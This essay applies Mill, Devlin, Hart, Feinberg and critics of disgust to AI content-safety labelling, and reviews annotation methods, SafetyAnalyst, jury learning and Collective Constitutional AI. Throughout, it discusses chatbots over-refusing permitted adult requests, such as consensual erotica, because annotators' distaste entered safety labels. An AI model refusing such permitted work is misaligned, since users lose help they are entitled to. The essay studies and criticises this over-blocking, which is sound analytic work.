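In *On Liberty*, Mill argued that a society may use power over an adult against that person's will only to prevent harm to others, and that the person's own good, physical or moral, is not a sufficient reason. He applied this principle to "the moral coercion of public opinion" as well as to legal penalties.

John Stuart Mill expected the reply that disgusted people are themselves harmed. Many people, he wrote, "consider as an injury to themselves any conduct which they have a distaste for". He answered that a person's attachment to their own opinion deserves more weight than a stranger's offence at it, just as an owner's wish to keep a purse deserves more weight than a thief's wish to take it. He accepted that many Muslims felt sincere disgust at people eating pork, but he didn't think this would justify a ban even in a country with a Muslim majority, because the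 public has no business interfering with personal tastes. Most of his readers ate pork, so he was asking them to imagine a majority restricting them out of disgust.

The harm principle is only as clear as the word "harm". In a chapter reprinted in *HUL 360*, a university course packet (Burra, 2018), the philosopher John Kleinig points out that defining harm as a setback to interests doesn't settle much until someone decides which interests count. He also notes that an act can be remote from the injury, as when one person supplies a gun and another fires it. Most harm from text is remote because a reader has to act on what they read. A policy writer who is free to name any distant injury can defend almost any ban as harm prevention. Kleinig adds that for Mill, harm is necessary but not sufficient for interference, so a small or improbable harm doesn't oblige anyone to impose a restriction.

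Mill's argument doesn't fit neatly when a company declines to write erotica, because the user can write the story unaided or try another chatbot. It is stronger against a government that orders every company to refuse, or a market whose few products all exclude erotica. Even where nobody is coerced, his argument about pork explains why onlookers' disgust is a bad reason to call something harmful.

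### Devlin and Hart

In 1957 a British government committee chaired by John Wolfenden recommended legalising private sex between consenting men, on the grounds that private morality is "not the law's business". Devlin (1959), in *The Enforcement of Morals*, replied that the law already enforced morality. A killer, for example, cannot use the victim's consent as a defence. Duelling, suicide pacts and incest between adult siblings can all take place in private without corrupting or exploiting anyone, and few people wanted to legalise all of them. In his view, such acts are offences against society as well as against any victim.

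Devlin argued that people need shared ideas about how to live in order to form a society. His example was monogamy. Even if someone in England proved that polygamy was better, he said, monogamy was built into the house they had chosen to live in, and nobody could remove it without bringing the house down. He thought a society was as entitled to defend its morality as to defend its government against treason.

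Devlin treated disgust as a sign of how strongly people feel. He said that no society could do without "intolerance, indignation, and disgust", and that disgust which is "deeply felt and not manufactured" suggests that people are close to the limit of what they can tolerate. The Victorian Web's *Devlin's Disintegration Thesis* stresses that he also wanted lawmakers to allow as much individual liberty as possible, respect privacy, and act slowly in case the public's indignation faded. He thought it would be wrong to act on disgust alone, and asked people to judge "calmly and dispassionately" whether a practice injured society.

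He also required more than a majority vote. His standard was whether a jury of twelve people chosen at random could be expected to agree unanimously after discussion. The five invented annotators who voted three to two against the fetish story would fall well short of this. A developer who trains a model on majority labels therefore acts on other people's disgust with less agreement than the best-known defender of doing so required.

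The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart first answered Devlin in a radio talk in July 1959. According to Lee, in *Radio, The Listener and The Times*, Hart wanted legislators faced with public revulsion to ask whether it was based on "ignorance, superstition, or misunderstanding". He developed his reply in *Law, Liberty and Morality* (1963), part of which Burra reprints. Hart agreed that a society needs some shared morality, such as rules against killing and theft. But he found no evidence that people who broke sexual conventions were hostile to society in other ways. He thought Devlin's claim about social collapse deserved no more respect than the emperor Justinian's belief that homosexuality caused earthquakes.

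Hart argued that Devlin could do without evidence only by treating a society as identical to its current morality, so that any moral change would destroy it. Hart compared moral change to peacefully amending a constitution, which a society can survive and even benefit from. He also offered other explanations for the laws Devlin cited. A legislature might reject consent as a defence to assault to protect people from their own bad decisions, and it might ban cruelty to animals because animals suffer.

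Criminal law theorists in the 1960s generally thought that Hart had won his debate with Devlin. Yet Lacey (2022), in *Patrick Devlin's The Enforcement of Morals revisited*, reports that well over half the contributors to a 2013 journal issue on the debate thought Devlin had the better argument. Feinberg (1987), in *Some Unswept Debris from the Hart-Devlin Debate*, considers Devlin's claim about social collapse indefensible but takes another of his arguments seriously. Judges punish a cruel offender more severely than a merciful one who committed the same crime, which seems to show that the law punishes wickedness as well as harm. Feinberg replies that football referees penalise a deliberate foul more heavily than an accidental one because fairness requires it, even though the game doesn't exist to improve anyone's character. Similarly, a harm taxonomy could treat malicious fraud as worse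 than careless misinformation without having a category for wickedness.

Devlin's argument works better for small groups than for countries. A knitting forum whose members start posting pictures of injuries may stop being the community people joined. Its moderators can remove them without claiming that the pictures hurt anyone, and a member who likes them can post them elsewhere, which is easier than leaving a country.

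### Feinberg's offence principle

Mill accepted that some acts which are nobody's business in private may offend against decency in public. Feinberg (1988), in *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law*, turned this exception into the principle that preventing shock, disgust or revulsion is always a relevant reason for a legal prohibition, though other considerations may outweigh it.

Feinberg asks readers to imagine travelling by bus to an important appointment while nearby passengers eat vomit or mutilate a corpse. As Simpson (2018) explains in *Regulating Offense, Nurturing Offense*, Feinberg objects to these passengers because they seize other people's attention in a place those people can't reasonably leave, not because they are abnormal. A piercing noise from next door does the same, and both leave people less free to get on with their lives.

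Feinberg then weighs the seriousness of the offence against the value of the conduct. Offence is more serious when it is intense, lasts a long time and would affect most people. It is less serious when people can easily avoid it, and it counts for little or nothing when they knowingly agreed to the risk. For the conduct, he considers how much it matters to the person doing it, its value to society (including the value of free expression), and whether the person could do it at another time or place. Simester and von Hirsch (2002), in *Rethinking the Offense Principle*, observe that this is stricter than adding up everyone's pleasure and displeasure, because the result has to favour prohibition strongly.

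Here is how the weighing applies to an explicit story about consenting adults.

| What Feinberg weighs | An adult asks a chatbot for the story | The chatbot shows it to someone who asked for a recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity | Probably none, since the reader wanted it | Possibly strong |
| Duration | Ends when the reader stops | Short, unless it keeps happening |
| Avoidability | Complete, because nobody sees it without asking | None until the first lines have appeared |
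| Consent | Given | Absent |
| Value of the conduct | Entertainment, and perhaps literary merit | None to someone who wants to cook |
| Alternatives | The reader has to find another source | The chatbot could wait until someone asks |

Nothing in the first case justifies a restriction. The second case provides a good reason to stop the chatbot from showing the story unasked, but no reason to stop it from ever writing one. The wording is identical in both cases, so a classifier given only the text can't distinguish them.

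Feinberg, in *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, reaches the same conclusion about print. An obscene billboard in Times Square, or a pornographic handbill thrust at pedestrians, is hard to avoid. An obscene book on a shelf offends nobody, because the people who open it want to read it and everyone else can leave it closed. His one exception is protecting children, which he thought restrictions on sales could do. A chatbot's answer to a private request is much more like the book than the billboard.

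An annotator who reads the story for work may be seriously offended by it and unable to avoid it. That offense would count under Feinberg's test, but it is a reason to give annotators warnings, breaks and the right to decline material. Refusing the user's request would not help an annotator who has already read the story.

Some people are disturbed just to know that such stories exist. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, Feinberg argues that anyone who would punish unwitnessed and harmless conduct must either rely on the offence principle or admit to legal moralism, the view that an act's immorality is itself a reason to forbid it. The offence principle is hard to rely on here, because no one has to see the story. If the objectors are upset only because they think the story is immoral, their real complaint is about its immorality, and they need to defend that complaint directly.

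Simester and von Hirsch think Feinberg still gives too much weight to bare dislike. A stranger's garish orange tie may annoy someone, but that isn't a reason for the stranger to take it off. If enough people became irritated enough by beggars, Feinberg's weighing could in principle support a ban on begging, even though beggars may have no other way to live. Simester and von Hirsch would therefore require a wrong as well as an unpleasant feeling. An insult qualifies because it demeans someone, and sex in a public park qualifies because people have a claim not to be drawn into strangers' intimate lives. By this standard, an annotator who marks a text as offensive should be able to say what is wrong with it beyond calling it revolting.

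Simpson argues that even if offence restricts people's freedom, laws against it may encourage people to take offence more often. He distinguishes between the immediate recoil at an ugly sight and the lasting grievance that people can build on it, and argues that regulation probably fosters the grievance, though he doesn't measure this effect. If he is right, a company that treated every complaint as proof of harm could receive more complaints.

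Feinberg also worried that people would use the offence principle to suppress innocent things that arouse "groundless repugnance". His early safeguard was to count an offence only if almost anyone in the country would feel it, regardless of sect, race, age or sex. This would rule out many parochial norms, but it would also ignore an insult to a minority's religion that leaves the majority unmoved. *Offensive Conduct*, a thesis on the subject, similarly argues that the law's "standard person" leaves out the interests of vulnerable groups, and that special reasons can sometimes justify protecting a culture's particular sensibilities. In his later work, Feinberg weighs how many people are offended, which leaves more room for minorities but gives less protection against local taboos.

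### Is disgust evidence of a wrong?

Distaste might be a poor reason in itself to restrict something, but it might still be a useful warning of possible harm. People are right to investigate whether that harm is real.

The best-known case for trusting disgust is Leon Kass's 1997 essay "The Wisdom of Repugnance", written after scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep. Kass admitted that revulsion is not an argument, and that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them. In crucial cases, though, he thought repugnance was "the emotional expression of deep wisdom, beyond reason's power fully to articulate it". His examples included father-daughter incest, sex with animals, mutilating a corpse and eating human flesh. Most people are more certain that these are wrong than of any argument against them. Kass saw no reason to distrust the revulsion just because someone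 can't give a complete argument for it.

Kass's appeal to disgust is stronger than critics sometimes allow. Every moral argument starts from some judgement that people accept without proof, such as that suffering is bad, and Kass can ask why disgust shouldn't be a starting point too. His essay also argues that cloning would be an unethical experiment on the resulting child and would turn having children into a kind of manufacture. Readers can assess those reasons whether or not cloning disgusts them.

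Nussbaum replies that disgust is a bad guide because it is a fear of contamination that people extend far beyond anything dangerous. For instance, they refuse juice that has touched a sterilised cockroach, although they know it is safe. Nussbaum argues that people also project this fear onto groups they wish to keep at a distance. Antisemites described Jews as slimy or foul, and people have said similar things about women, gay men and members of low castes. Many white Americans once felt about interracial marriage much as Kass felt about cloning, and they could not have learned from the feeling itself that they were mistaken. Nussbaum considers anger a better guide, because an angry person claims that someone has done wrong, and others can check the claim. But she accepts disgust as a basis for laws against things like the stench of sewage.

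Her historical examples are strong evidence against treating disgust as proof, but they don't show that it is uninformative. In "The Good and the Gross" (2013), the philosopher Alexandra Plakias argues that the case against disgust could also discredit other emotions behind moral judgements, since they can mislead too. Lynch mobs, for instance, were often angry. Plakias suggests that moral disgust tracks something real, because bad behaviour can spread through a group by imitation, much as an infection does, and disgust leads people to keep their distance.

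In "Foul Behavior" (2017), Victor Kumar says he thinks disgust is a fitting response to cheating, dishonesty and exploitation, which pollute relationships by destroying trust. A 2009 experiment by Hanah Chapman and colleagues gives this some support, because people who received unfair offers in a money game tensed the same facial muscle as people who tasted something bitter.

Daniel Kelly is much more sceptical. In *Yuck!* (2011), he argues that disgust evolved to protect people from poisons and parasites. Avoiding safe food does little harm, but eating something poisonous can kill, so disgust gives many false alarms. People later came to use the same emotion to enforce norms and mark off outsiders, where it is still prone to false alarms. Kelly concludes that disgust deserves no weight in justifying a moral judgement.

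Kelly and Kumar can both be partly right, because a response can be fitting when it occurs and still be unreliable as a test. Disgust at a swindler may be entirely appropriate, but a well-written fraud message doesn't usually cause any. How much disgust adds as evidence depends on how often it occurs in response to wrongful and to innocent things:

odds of a wrong, given disgust = odds beforehand × (share of wrongful items that disgust people ÷ share of innocent items that do)

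Suppose that one in ten of the stories in a collection is wrongful in some way, for example because it sexualises a real person without consent. Suppose also that 80% of the wrongful stories disgust readers, along with 40% of the innocent ones. Disgust then doubles the odds from 1 to 9 to 2 to 9, which raises the probability of a wrong from 10% to about 18%. That justifies a closer look, but anyone who banned every disgusting story would be mistaken about four times in five. If the readers also despise the people portrayed, they might be disgusted by 80% of the innocent stories too, and their disgust would then reveal nothing. (The figures are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones.)

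The closer look may sometimes reveal an interest that everyone had overlooked. Feinberg imagines a man who tortures his own dogs to death on a remote ranch where no one can hear them. Under a principle that covers only harm to people, he does nothing wrong. Nearly everyone is revolted, and Feinberg thinks the best response is to extend the principle to animals, who have an interest in not suffering cruelly. This is about as good an example as Kass could want, although compassion for the dogs would have led to the same conclusion. Once someone has identified the suffering, it justifies the ban without any appeal to disgust.

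### Is a harm-only standard itself parochial?

People who object to something harmless may have a wider idea of what can injure a person, though this discussion has so far assumed that they are mistaken about harm. Richard Shweder's three moral codes help explain this wider idea: the ethics of autonomy (harm and rights), community (duty and hierarchy) and divinity (purity and degradation).

In a 1987 study, Shweder, Manamohan Mahapatra and Joan Miller asked people in Chicago and the Indian temple town of Bhubaneswar to judge 39 cases. Brahmans in Bhubaneswar considered it one of the most serious wrongs for an eldest son to have his hair cut and eat chicken the day after his father's death. Most of the Americans saw nothing wrong with it. The Brahmans believed the son was neglecting mourning duties that his father's soul depended on. They also objected to a widow eating fish, because they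 believed this "hot" food would arouse her desires and lead her to offend her husband's spirit.

The Brahmans believed that the acts they condemned had victims. If a father's soul survives and can suffer, he has a great deal to lose, and that is enough to meet Feinberg's definition of harm. A policy writer in California who classifies the case as taboo has taken a position on whether souls exist, perhaps without noticing. The same policy writer might readily accept emotional distress as harm, although it is also invisible. From the perspective of the Brahmans in Bhubaneswar, a "harm-only" taxonomy looks like the ethics of autonomy presented as common ground.

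The idea of degradation also appears in secular Western societies. In 1995 France's highest administrative court upheld a town's ban on dwarf-throwing, a nightclub entertainment in which customers threw a man with dwarfism onto a mattress. The court held that the show violated human dignity, even though the performer, Manuel Wackenheim, consented, wore protective gear and wanted to keep the job. He replied that he was losing his livelihood, and that having work was part of his dignity. He took his case to the United Nations Human Rights Committee, which ruled against him in 2002. Someone who thinks the court was right believes that degradation can matter even when the person supposedly degraded disagrees.

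Hart had an answer to the charge that a harm-only standard is just one more morality. In the extract Burra reprints, he distinguishes "positive morality", the morality a group actually accepts, from "critical morality", the principles people use to judge any group's morality, including their own. Defenders of the harm principle don't argue that society should enforce it because it is popular, whereas Devlin's supporters think a norm's acceptance is at least part of the reason to enforce it. The two sides therefore disagree about more than which norms to impose. But people outside the liberal tradition may have critical principles of their own, so Hart's distinction doesn't show that they have to accept his.

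John Rawls gave a more ambitious answer. He argued that in a society whose members disagree deeply about religion and the good life, people should justify certain shared rules with reasons that others could reasonably accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the constraint of public reason and says it covers constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice. Almost anybody can recognise "this man will lose his savings" as a reason, but "this revolts us" and "this pollutes the soul" are poor public reasons because they mean nothing to people who don't share the revulsion or the belief.

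Critics object that Rawls asks only what *reasonable* citizens could accept, and that his definition of "reasonable" already includes a good deal of liberalism. Devout people have to set aside their most important convictions, while secular people give up much less. The objection has force, but public reason also protects devout people, because it prevents a secular or rival religious majority from imposing its disgust on them. Mill's pork eater and a Muslim in a mostly Christian country have the same reason to want such a rule. A chatbot used in many countries serves people who disagree even more widely than the citizens Rawls had in mind, although its content policy is not a constitution.

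The other difficulty with deferring to a community's norms is deciding who speaks for the community. One of the 39 cases concerned a husband who beat his wife "black and blue" because she had gone to the cinema alone after he told her not to. People in Bhubaneswar generally did not think he had done wrong. A taxonomy that deferred to them would treat the beating as acceptable despite the harm to the wife. The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued in "Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?" that group rights often strengthen the men who already control a group. Similarly, if a chatbot refused to discuss homosexuality wherever most people disapproved of it, the refusals would affect gay teenagers, who have the fewest other people to ask.

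This reply works well against norms that heavily burden dissenters, but many norms don't. In many Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander communities, seeing the image or hearing the name of someone who has died can cause serious distress. Australian broadcasters commonly show a warning before programmes that may include either. Viewers who share the norm can switch off, and everyone else, including dissenters within the community, can watch. The broadcasters don't have to decide whether the image injures the dead person's spirit.

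### "Harmful" or "unwanted here"

These disputes are easier to handle if a taxonomy has two labels. Policy writers could keep "harmful" for items that damage someone's interests, and use "unwanted here" for items that a particular audience or operator would rather not have in a particular place. The views differ on when each label is justified:

| View | When the item is "harmful" | When it may be "unwanted here" |
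|---|---|---|
| Mill | It injures someone other than a consenting adult user | A group sets rules for its own space and people can go elsewhere |
| Feinberg | It sets back someone's interests | It would seriously offend people who can't easily avoid it |
| Devlin | It threatens the morality that holds a society together | Any twelve people chosen at random would find it intolerable |
| Kass | Its wrongness may be clear before anyone can explain it | Repugnance is a reason for caution |
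| Nussbaum | Someone can identify the wrong without appealing to disgust | It is a nuisance like a foul smell, and the disgust isn't aimed at a group |
| Plakias and Kumar | It involves a wrong, such as exploitation, that disgust can help to reveal | Disgust alone doesn't settle the matter |
| Ethics of divinity | It degrades a soul or something sacred | The label may understate the injury |

Most of these philosophers did not discuss content labels, so the table extends their arguments to a new case. The sharpest disagreement is over degradation. A Brahman who believes that a text harms the dead could fairly object that the label "unwanted here" reduces a grave injury to a preference. A developer who needs one label for every country can reply that this label lets the Brahman's community keep the text out without committing everyone else to a belief in souls.

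The choice of label also matters because developers reuse safety labels, so a story marked "harmful" for a children's product may end up in the training data of a chatbot for adults. If the label were "unwanted in a children's product", the next developer would know to reconsider the label, and an adult who asked for the story would not be told that the request was dangerous. MLCommons comes close to this by letting operators switch off its category for sexual content, though it still lists the category as a hazard.

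Calling something "unwanted here" can also hide a harm. American restaurants that refused to serve Black customers were also declaring people unwanted. An operator who blocks all explicit sex is setting a product's tone, but one who allows stories about straight couples holding hands and blocks the same stories about gay couples is excluding people. Feinberg's weighing would count against the second operator, because the excluded users lose something important to them, while the offended users can avoid the stories by not asking for them.

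## How can oversight tell harm from distaste, and who settles disputed cases?

A developer with separate labels for "harmful" and "unwanted here" still needs annotators who can tell which one applies. Four methods could help, and two examples will show where each method succeeds or fails. One is a story about a consensual fetish that an adult asks a chatbot to write. The other is a sexual image of a real person, made without that person's consent. Both may disgust an annotator, but only the image has an evident victim.

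### Decide what the labels are for

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two purposes of annotation. Descriptive annotation records what each annotator believes. Prescriptive annotation asks all annotators to apply the same written rule, even if they disagree with it. If a dataset's builders don't choose between these, nobody can later tell whether a label reflects the rule or the annotator's opinion.

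To illustrate the difference, the researchers randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| What the group received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about whether they personally felt the post was hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about whether it met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
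| The same question about criteria, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement. Only the detailed guidelines made much difference. Annotators given the short definition agreed with each other no more than those who gave their own views, and the same posts tended to divide both groups, so the definition probably left people to rely on personal judgement. The definition that Davani and colleagues gave their participants did narrow regional differences somewhat, but a policy that covers sexual content in one line still leaves a lot of room for distaste.

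High agreement between annotators doesn't make a rule right. If the guidelines class all explicit sex as harmful "regardless of consent", careful annotators will label both the fetish story and the non-consensual image harmful, and their kappa will be excellent. If the same annotators are told to judge whether a real person failed to consent, they will separate the two. Prescriptive annotation therefore leaves the decision to the policy writer. One clear advantage, as Röttger and colleagues point out, is that outsiders can read a written rule and object to it. But no guidelines cover every case, and the researchers accept that annotators' biases can persist even where the guidance is explicit.

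*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record which guideline each label rests on, because datasets normally lose that information. An annotator who wants to mark the fetish story harmful would then have to cite a rule, not just their own revulsion. If a rule turned out to be bad, reviewers could also find and reconsider every label that depended on it.

Descriptive labels are better suited to finding out what people would rather not see. Röttger and colleagues cite a 2021 survey of eight countries by Jiang and colleagues, in which views on how harmful sexually explicit language is varied strongly between countries. Respondents everywhere rated support for mass murder or human trafficking as very harmful. A developer could treat wide agreement as grounds for a shared rule and strong variation as a reason for local settings, although the agreement might also come from a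 taboo that all eight countries share.

### Ask separate questions

When annotators rate how "harmful or offensive" something is, the rating doesn't show which of the two they meant. Wang and colleagues did separate annotators' own reactions from the reactions they expected of others, and they recommend that future tasks do the same. They also suggest asking for a primary and a secondary concern, so that an annotator who flags nudity can also record a stereotype in the same picture. The annotators' comments point to a further distinction, between the prompt and the image. Although the instructions told annotators to concentrate on the image, one wrote, "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is."

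For the two examples, a fuller set of questions might produce answers like these:

| Question | Fetish story | Non-consensual image |
|---|---|---|
| Does this bother you? | Perhaps | Probably |
| Would it bother the people likely to see it? | No, because the reader asked for it | Yes, above all the person shown |
| Is anyone worse off because of it, and if so, who? | Nobody the annotator can name | The person shown |
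| Should the system refuse to make it? | Not on these answers | Yes |

It is worth asking annotators separately whether a comment should be allowed, because people often tolerate things that offend them. Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023), in *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, had Americans rate 2,310 YouTube comments on political news, with about 20 ratings per comment, and asked whether social media should allow each one. Of the general political comments that each group found offensive, Democrats and Republicans would each have removed 23% and Independents 17%. A developer who blocked everything these annotators called offensive would therefore go against their wishes about four times in five. These answers were about social media, and people might be stricter or more lenient about a chatbot.

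The researchers also asked each group to predict what the others would find offensive, which they call vicarious offence. Accurate predictions would let a small team of annotators stand in for an audience it doesn't belong to, but the predictions were poor. Democrats and Independents agreed more about what would offend Republicans than any other two groups agreed about a third, yet both were largely wrong. A team without Republicans would have produced consistent labels and seen no sign of the error. Republicans were the worst at predicting what would offend the other two groups.

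Errors of this kind could lead to over-blocking. If people overestimate one another's disgust, as many of Wang and colleagues' annotators may have done, a taboo can persist in the labels after most people have stopped holding it. Asking the intended audience directly is safer than asking others to guess. It is also unclear whether guesses about other people are more consistent. Wang and colleagues write that their annotators agreed more about harm to themselves, but the agreement scores they print are higher for harm to others (0.658) than for harm to self (0.568).

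Asking about disgust and harm separately will fail if the first answer affects the second. Someone who has just written that a story is repulsive may feel pressure to say it hurts somebody. Researchers can check for this by asking about harm first in half the cases. The 1993 interviews suggest people can keep the two answers separate, but if Schein and Gray are right, many annotators will see a victim in the fetish story whichever question comes first.

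### Require a victim, a route and a likelihood

An annotator who has to say who gets hurt, how, and how probably can't simply tick "harmful". Li, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *SafetyAnalyst*, built an automated version of this requirement. Their system takes a user's request, assumes that a chatbot answers it helpfully, and works through the consequences:

1. It lists the people, groups and institutions that the answer might affect.
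2. For each of them, it lists actions that could cause harm, such as fraud or a breach of privacy, and actions that could bring a benefit.
3. For each action, it lists the effects, such as injury, lost money or damage to someone's reputation.
4. It rates each effect as low, medium or high in likelihood (below 30%, 30–70%, above 70%), grades its severity on four levels, and notes whether it would be immediate.

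The result is a branching "harm-benefit tree". A separate formula then adds up the branches:

harmfulness = sum over all effects of (action weight × likelihood weight × severity weight × timing weight)

The system subtracts a request's benefits, at a discount, from its harms and calls the request unsafe if the total is above zero. The formula has only 28 adjustable numbers, so anyone can see why a request failed. In the researchers' worked example, a question about how phishing scams work scored −0.05, just low enough to count as safe. The harm to potential fraud victims nearly outweighed the benefit to people who would learn to recognise a scam.

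On standard tests, the system's F1 score averaged 0.81 across six sets of prompts, compared with 0.72 for the best specialised classifier and 0.82 for GPT-4. When the researchers randomly shuffled the likelihoods of harm, the F1 score on one set of ordinary prompts fell from 0.91 to 0.82, while shuffling the severity ratings changed almost nothing. The labels in these tests are consistent with people considering how probable a harm is when they decide what to call unsafe.

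But those labels, like the ones the researchers used to set the weights, came from existing annotators and language models. Li and colleagues say that the weights measure the values of whoever labelled the data. If those labellers found sex distasteful, their distaste would raise the weight on "sexual content", and the system would score better for copying that distaste.

Disgust can also enter directly, because the system's list of harmful effects includes "transient emotional changes", with disgust among the examples. A chain that ends with a reader feeling disgusted would therefore meet the requirement for a victim and a route to harm. The fitted weights limit the effect of this, since minor or improbable effects count for almost nothing.

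A calculation with invented weights shows how much the result still depends on which effects are listed. Suppose the tree for the fetish story contains one benefit, the reader's enjoyment, worth −0.08, and one harm, a small chance that the reader is mildly disgusted, worth zero. The story passes. Now suppose the tree also includes "society: loss of moral order", with medium likelihood and significant severity. If the action weight is 0.5, the likelihood weight 0.4 and the other weights 1, this adds 0.2. The total rises to 0.12, and the system blocks the story because of one imagined harm to society.

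For harmless prompts, the real system listed on average 9.9 affected parties, 2.9 harmful actions for each party and 3.1 effects for each action, or roughly 90 possible harms per prompt. People who were shown a sample of the harmful effects it listed found only 54.4% of them plausible. The system can also miss real harms. When asked about a post persuading parents to feed honey to babies under one, which can cause botulism, it didn't identify any physical harm to the babies. An annotator who relies on disgust might make the same mistake, because honey isn't disgusting, but the system presumably made it because it lacked medical knowledge.

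A human annotator can pass this test and still be biased. Someone who sees victims in whatever disgusts them will sincerely write that the fetish story "could traumatise the partner" or "normalises abuse", and tick "medium". Policy writers can tighten the test by excluding the reactions of onlookers, requiring a real person rather than a character, and asking what evidence supports the likelihood. The non-consensual image still passes easily, because it shows a real person who loses control over an intimate depiction as soon as someone makes or shares it. The claim about the story would need evidence of how such stories affect their readers. If studies found a harmful effect, the claim should be accepted, however the annotator came to think of it.

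### Change the disgusting detail and keep the effects

Instead of relying on annotators' reasons, researchers could change how disgusting an item is, keep its likely effects the same, and see whether the label moves. For the two examples, that takes four versions:

| Version | Label if only harm counts | Label if only disgust counts |
|---|---|---|
| Story with a fetish most readers find repellent | Safe | Harmful |
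| Same story, same consent and explicitness, with a milder act | Safe | Safe |
| Crude sexual image of a real person, without consent | Harmful | Harmful |
| Tasteful sexual image of the same person, without consent | Harmful | Safe |

The crude image tells researchers nothing, because both kinds of annotator condemn it. The repellent story reveals over-blocking and the tasteful image reveals under-blocking.

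The simple model of annotators' scores used earlier (harm, plus sensitivity times disgustingness, plus noise) shows why the comparison works. Two versions of a story have the same harm, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other:

difference in scores = sensitivity × difference in disgustingness

Suppose the repellent version has a disgustingness of 0.8 and the milder one 0.2, and annotators give them average harm scores of 0.58 and 0.22. Dividing the 0.36 gap in scores by the 0.6 gap in disgustingness gives a sensitivity of 0.6. Because the test compares items and not people, it can detect even a taboo that every annotator shares. It also catches annotators who sincerely see a victim in the repellent version, since their harm ratings would rise with the disgusting detail and the test measures that rise whatever the reason for it.

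Some of the images that Wang and colleagues used could almost serve as one half of such a pair. One image came from a prompt for red paint over a sleeping man. Annotators ticked "violent" 28 times and "not harmful" only 4 times, although they could read the prompt and some acknowledged in comments that the red was supposed to be paint. A second picture with blue paint would show how much of the reaction was due to the resemblance to blood. Without that comparison, the result could also mean that annotators were worried about viewers who wouldn't see the prompt.

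It is hard to change how disgusting a case is without also changing how harmful it is. A more repellent fetish may also carry a greater risk of infection or injury, and an annotator who rates it as more harmful for that reason isn't being squeamish. Researchers would need one group of people to rate how disgusting each version is and another, perhaps doctors or people who work with victims of abuse, to confirm that the likely consequences match. Language models could write the variants, but people should check them, since some of the edits GPT-4o made for Oesterling and colleagues' annotator policy models were useless.

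Each annotator should see only one version of a pair, because someone who sees both may notice the purpose of the test and adjust their answers. This makes the test more expensive. If ratings on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gap takes nearly 400 independent ratings of each kind of version, spread over many pairs. A company that buys labels by the hundred thousand can easily afford that. A gap would show that disgust affects the labels, but not which label is right. Annotators may have been too harsh on the repellent story, or they may have overlooked something in the milder one.

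### Who decides when people still disagree?

The four methods won't settle every disagreement. People may agree on the facts of the fetish story and still disagree over whether degradation is a harm, or over how much evidence of a remote harm is enough. Someone then has to decide, and the main proposals differ on who should.

| How to decide | Who has the final say | Who may lose out |
|---|---|---|
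| A chosen jury of annotators | Whoever picks the jurors | People nobody thought to include |
| Public votes on written principles | Groups large enough to affect the count | Small minorities |
| Local rules | Whoever speaks for the community | Dissenters within it |
| Adult opt-in | The user | Other people affected by the content |
| A policy supplied by the operator | The business running the product | Users with no alternative |
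| Personalised predictions | The user's own past ratings | Other people, and users who change their minds |

### Choosing a jury

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, object that majority voting determines whose opinion counts without anyone choosing. In their system, a developer specifies a jury, for example six men and six women divided equally among four ethnic groups. A model trained on every annotator's past labels then predicts how each juror would rate a new item. The system draws many juries that fit the description, averages the ratings within each jury, and takes the median of those averages as the verdict. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict.

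In the invented example of five annotators, replacing one person is enough to change the verdict. The original five gave the fetish story an average score of 0.55, above the cut-off of 0.5. If annotator D, who scored it 0.66, were replaced with someone who scored it 0.26, as A did, the average would drop to 0.47 and the story would pass. A developer who saw how easily the verdict changed might reasonably hesitate to call the story harmful.

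Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for judging toxic comments. The moderators' juries gave non-White jurors 2.9 times the share of influence that this group had in a large existing dataset, and non-binary jurors 31.5 times. The juries changed the verdict on 14% of comments. The choice of annotators therefore matters in practice, but the study doesn't establish that the new verdicts were better, since people disagreed about what "better" means. The study's system predicted individual annotators' ratings more accurately than a conventional model did, with an average error of 0.62 rating points compared with 1.05.

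The developer can also vary the jury by topic. A jury for the non-consensual image could reasonably include more women, who are the usual targets. One for the fetish story might include people who read such fiction and know how it affects them. But most datasets record age, sex and ethnicity, not squeamishness, and Saakyan and colleagues found that demographics explain little of how strict a person is. A demographically diverse jury could therefore share a taboo. Jury learning also predicts what each juror would have said alone, whereas Devlin wanted twelve people to agree after discussion.

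Gordon and colleagues argue that their method is progress "in the hands of a well-intentioned actor". The qualification matters because a developer who wanted to ban the story could choose a jury that would ban it, then cite the jury's decision as justification.

### Public votes on written principles

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried letting the public write the principles used to train a chatbot. They recruited 1,002 American adults, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region, though they screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. The participants proposed 1,127 statements about how an AI should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. Researchers from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project then turned the most widely supported ideas into a constitution and trained a model on it.

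They didn't simply count votes. Software sorted participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted, and each statement received a score:

group-aware consensus = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

Only statements that scored above about 0.72 went into the constitution. The score multiplies together the share of each group that likes a statement, to guard against a "tyranny of the majority". Suppose that group A has 70% of the participants and group B has the rest. If 95% of group A and 60% of group B like a statement, its overall support is 84.5%, which would win a simple majority vote. But its score is 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57, so it is left out.

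This protects a minority only if it is large and distinctive enough for the software to treat it as a group. Readers of fetish fiction might make up a few per cent of each of the two groups. A rule against writing such fiction could win 95% support in both, score 0.90 and pass easily. A principle allowing the fiction would need the same broad support, and if neither statement passed, the model would keep handling such requests as it already does. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) praises written constitutions as more open to debate than "opaque choices by crowdworkers", but cautions that the collective version still involves "a kind of rule by the majority".

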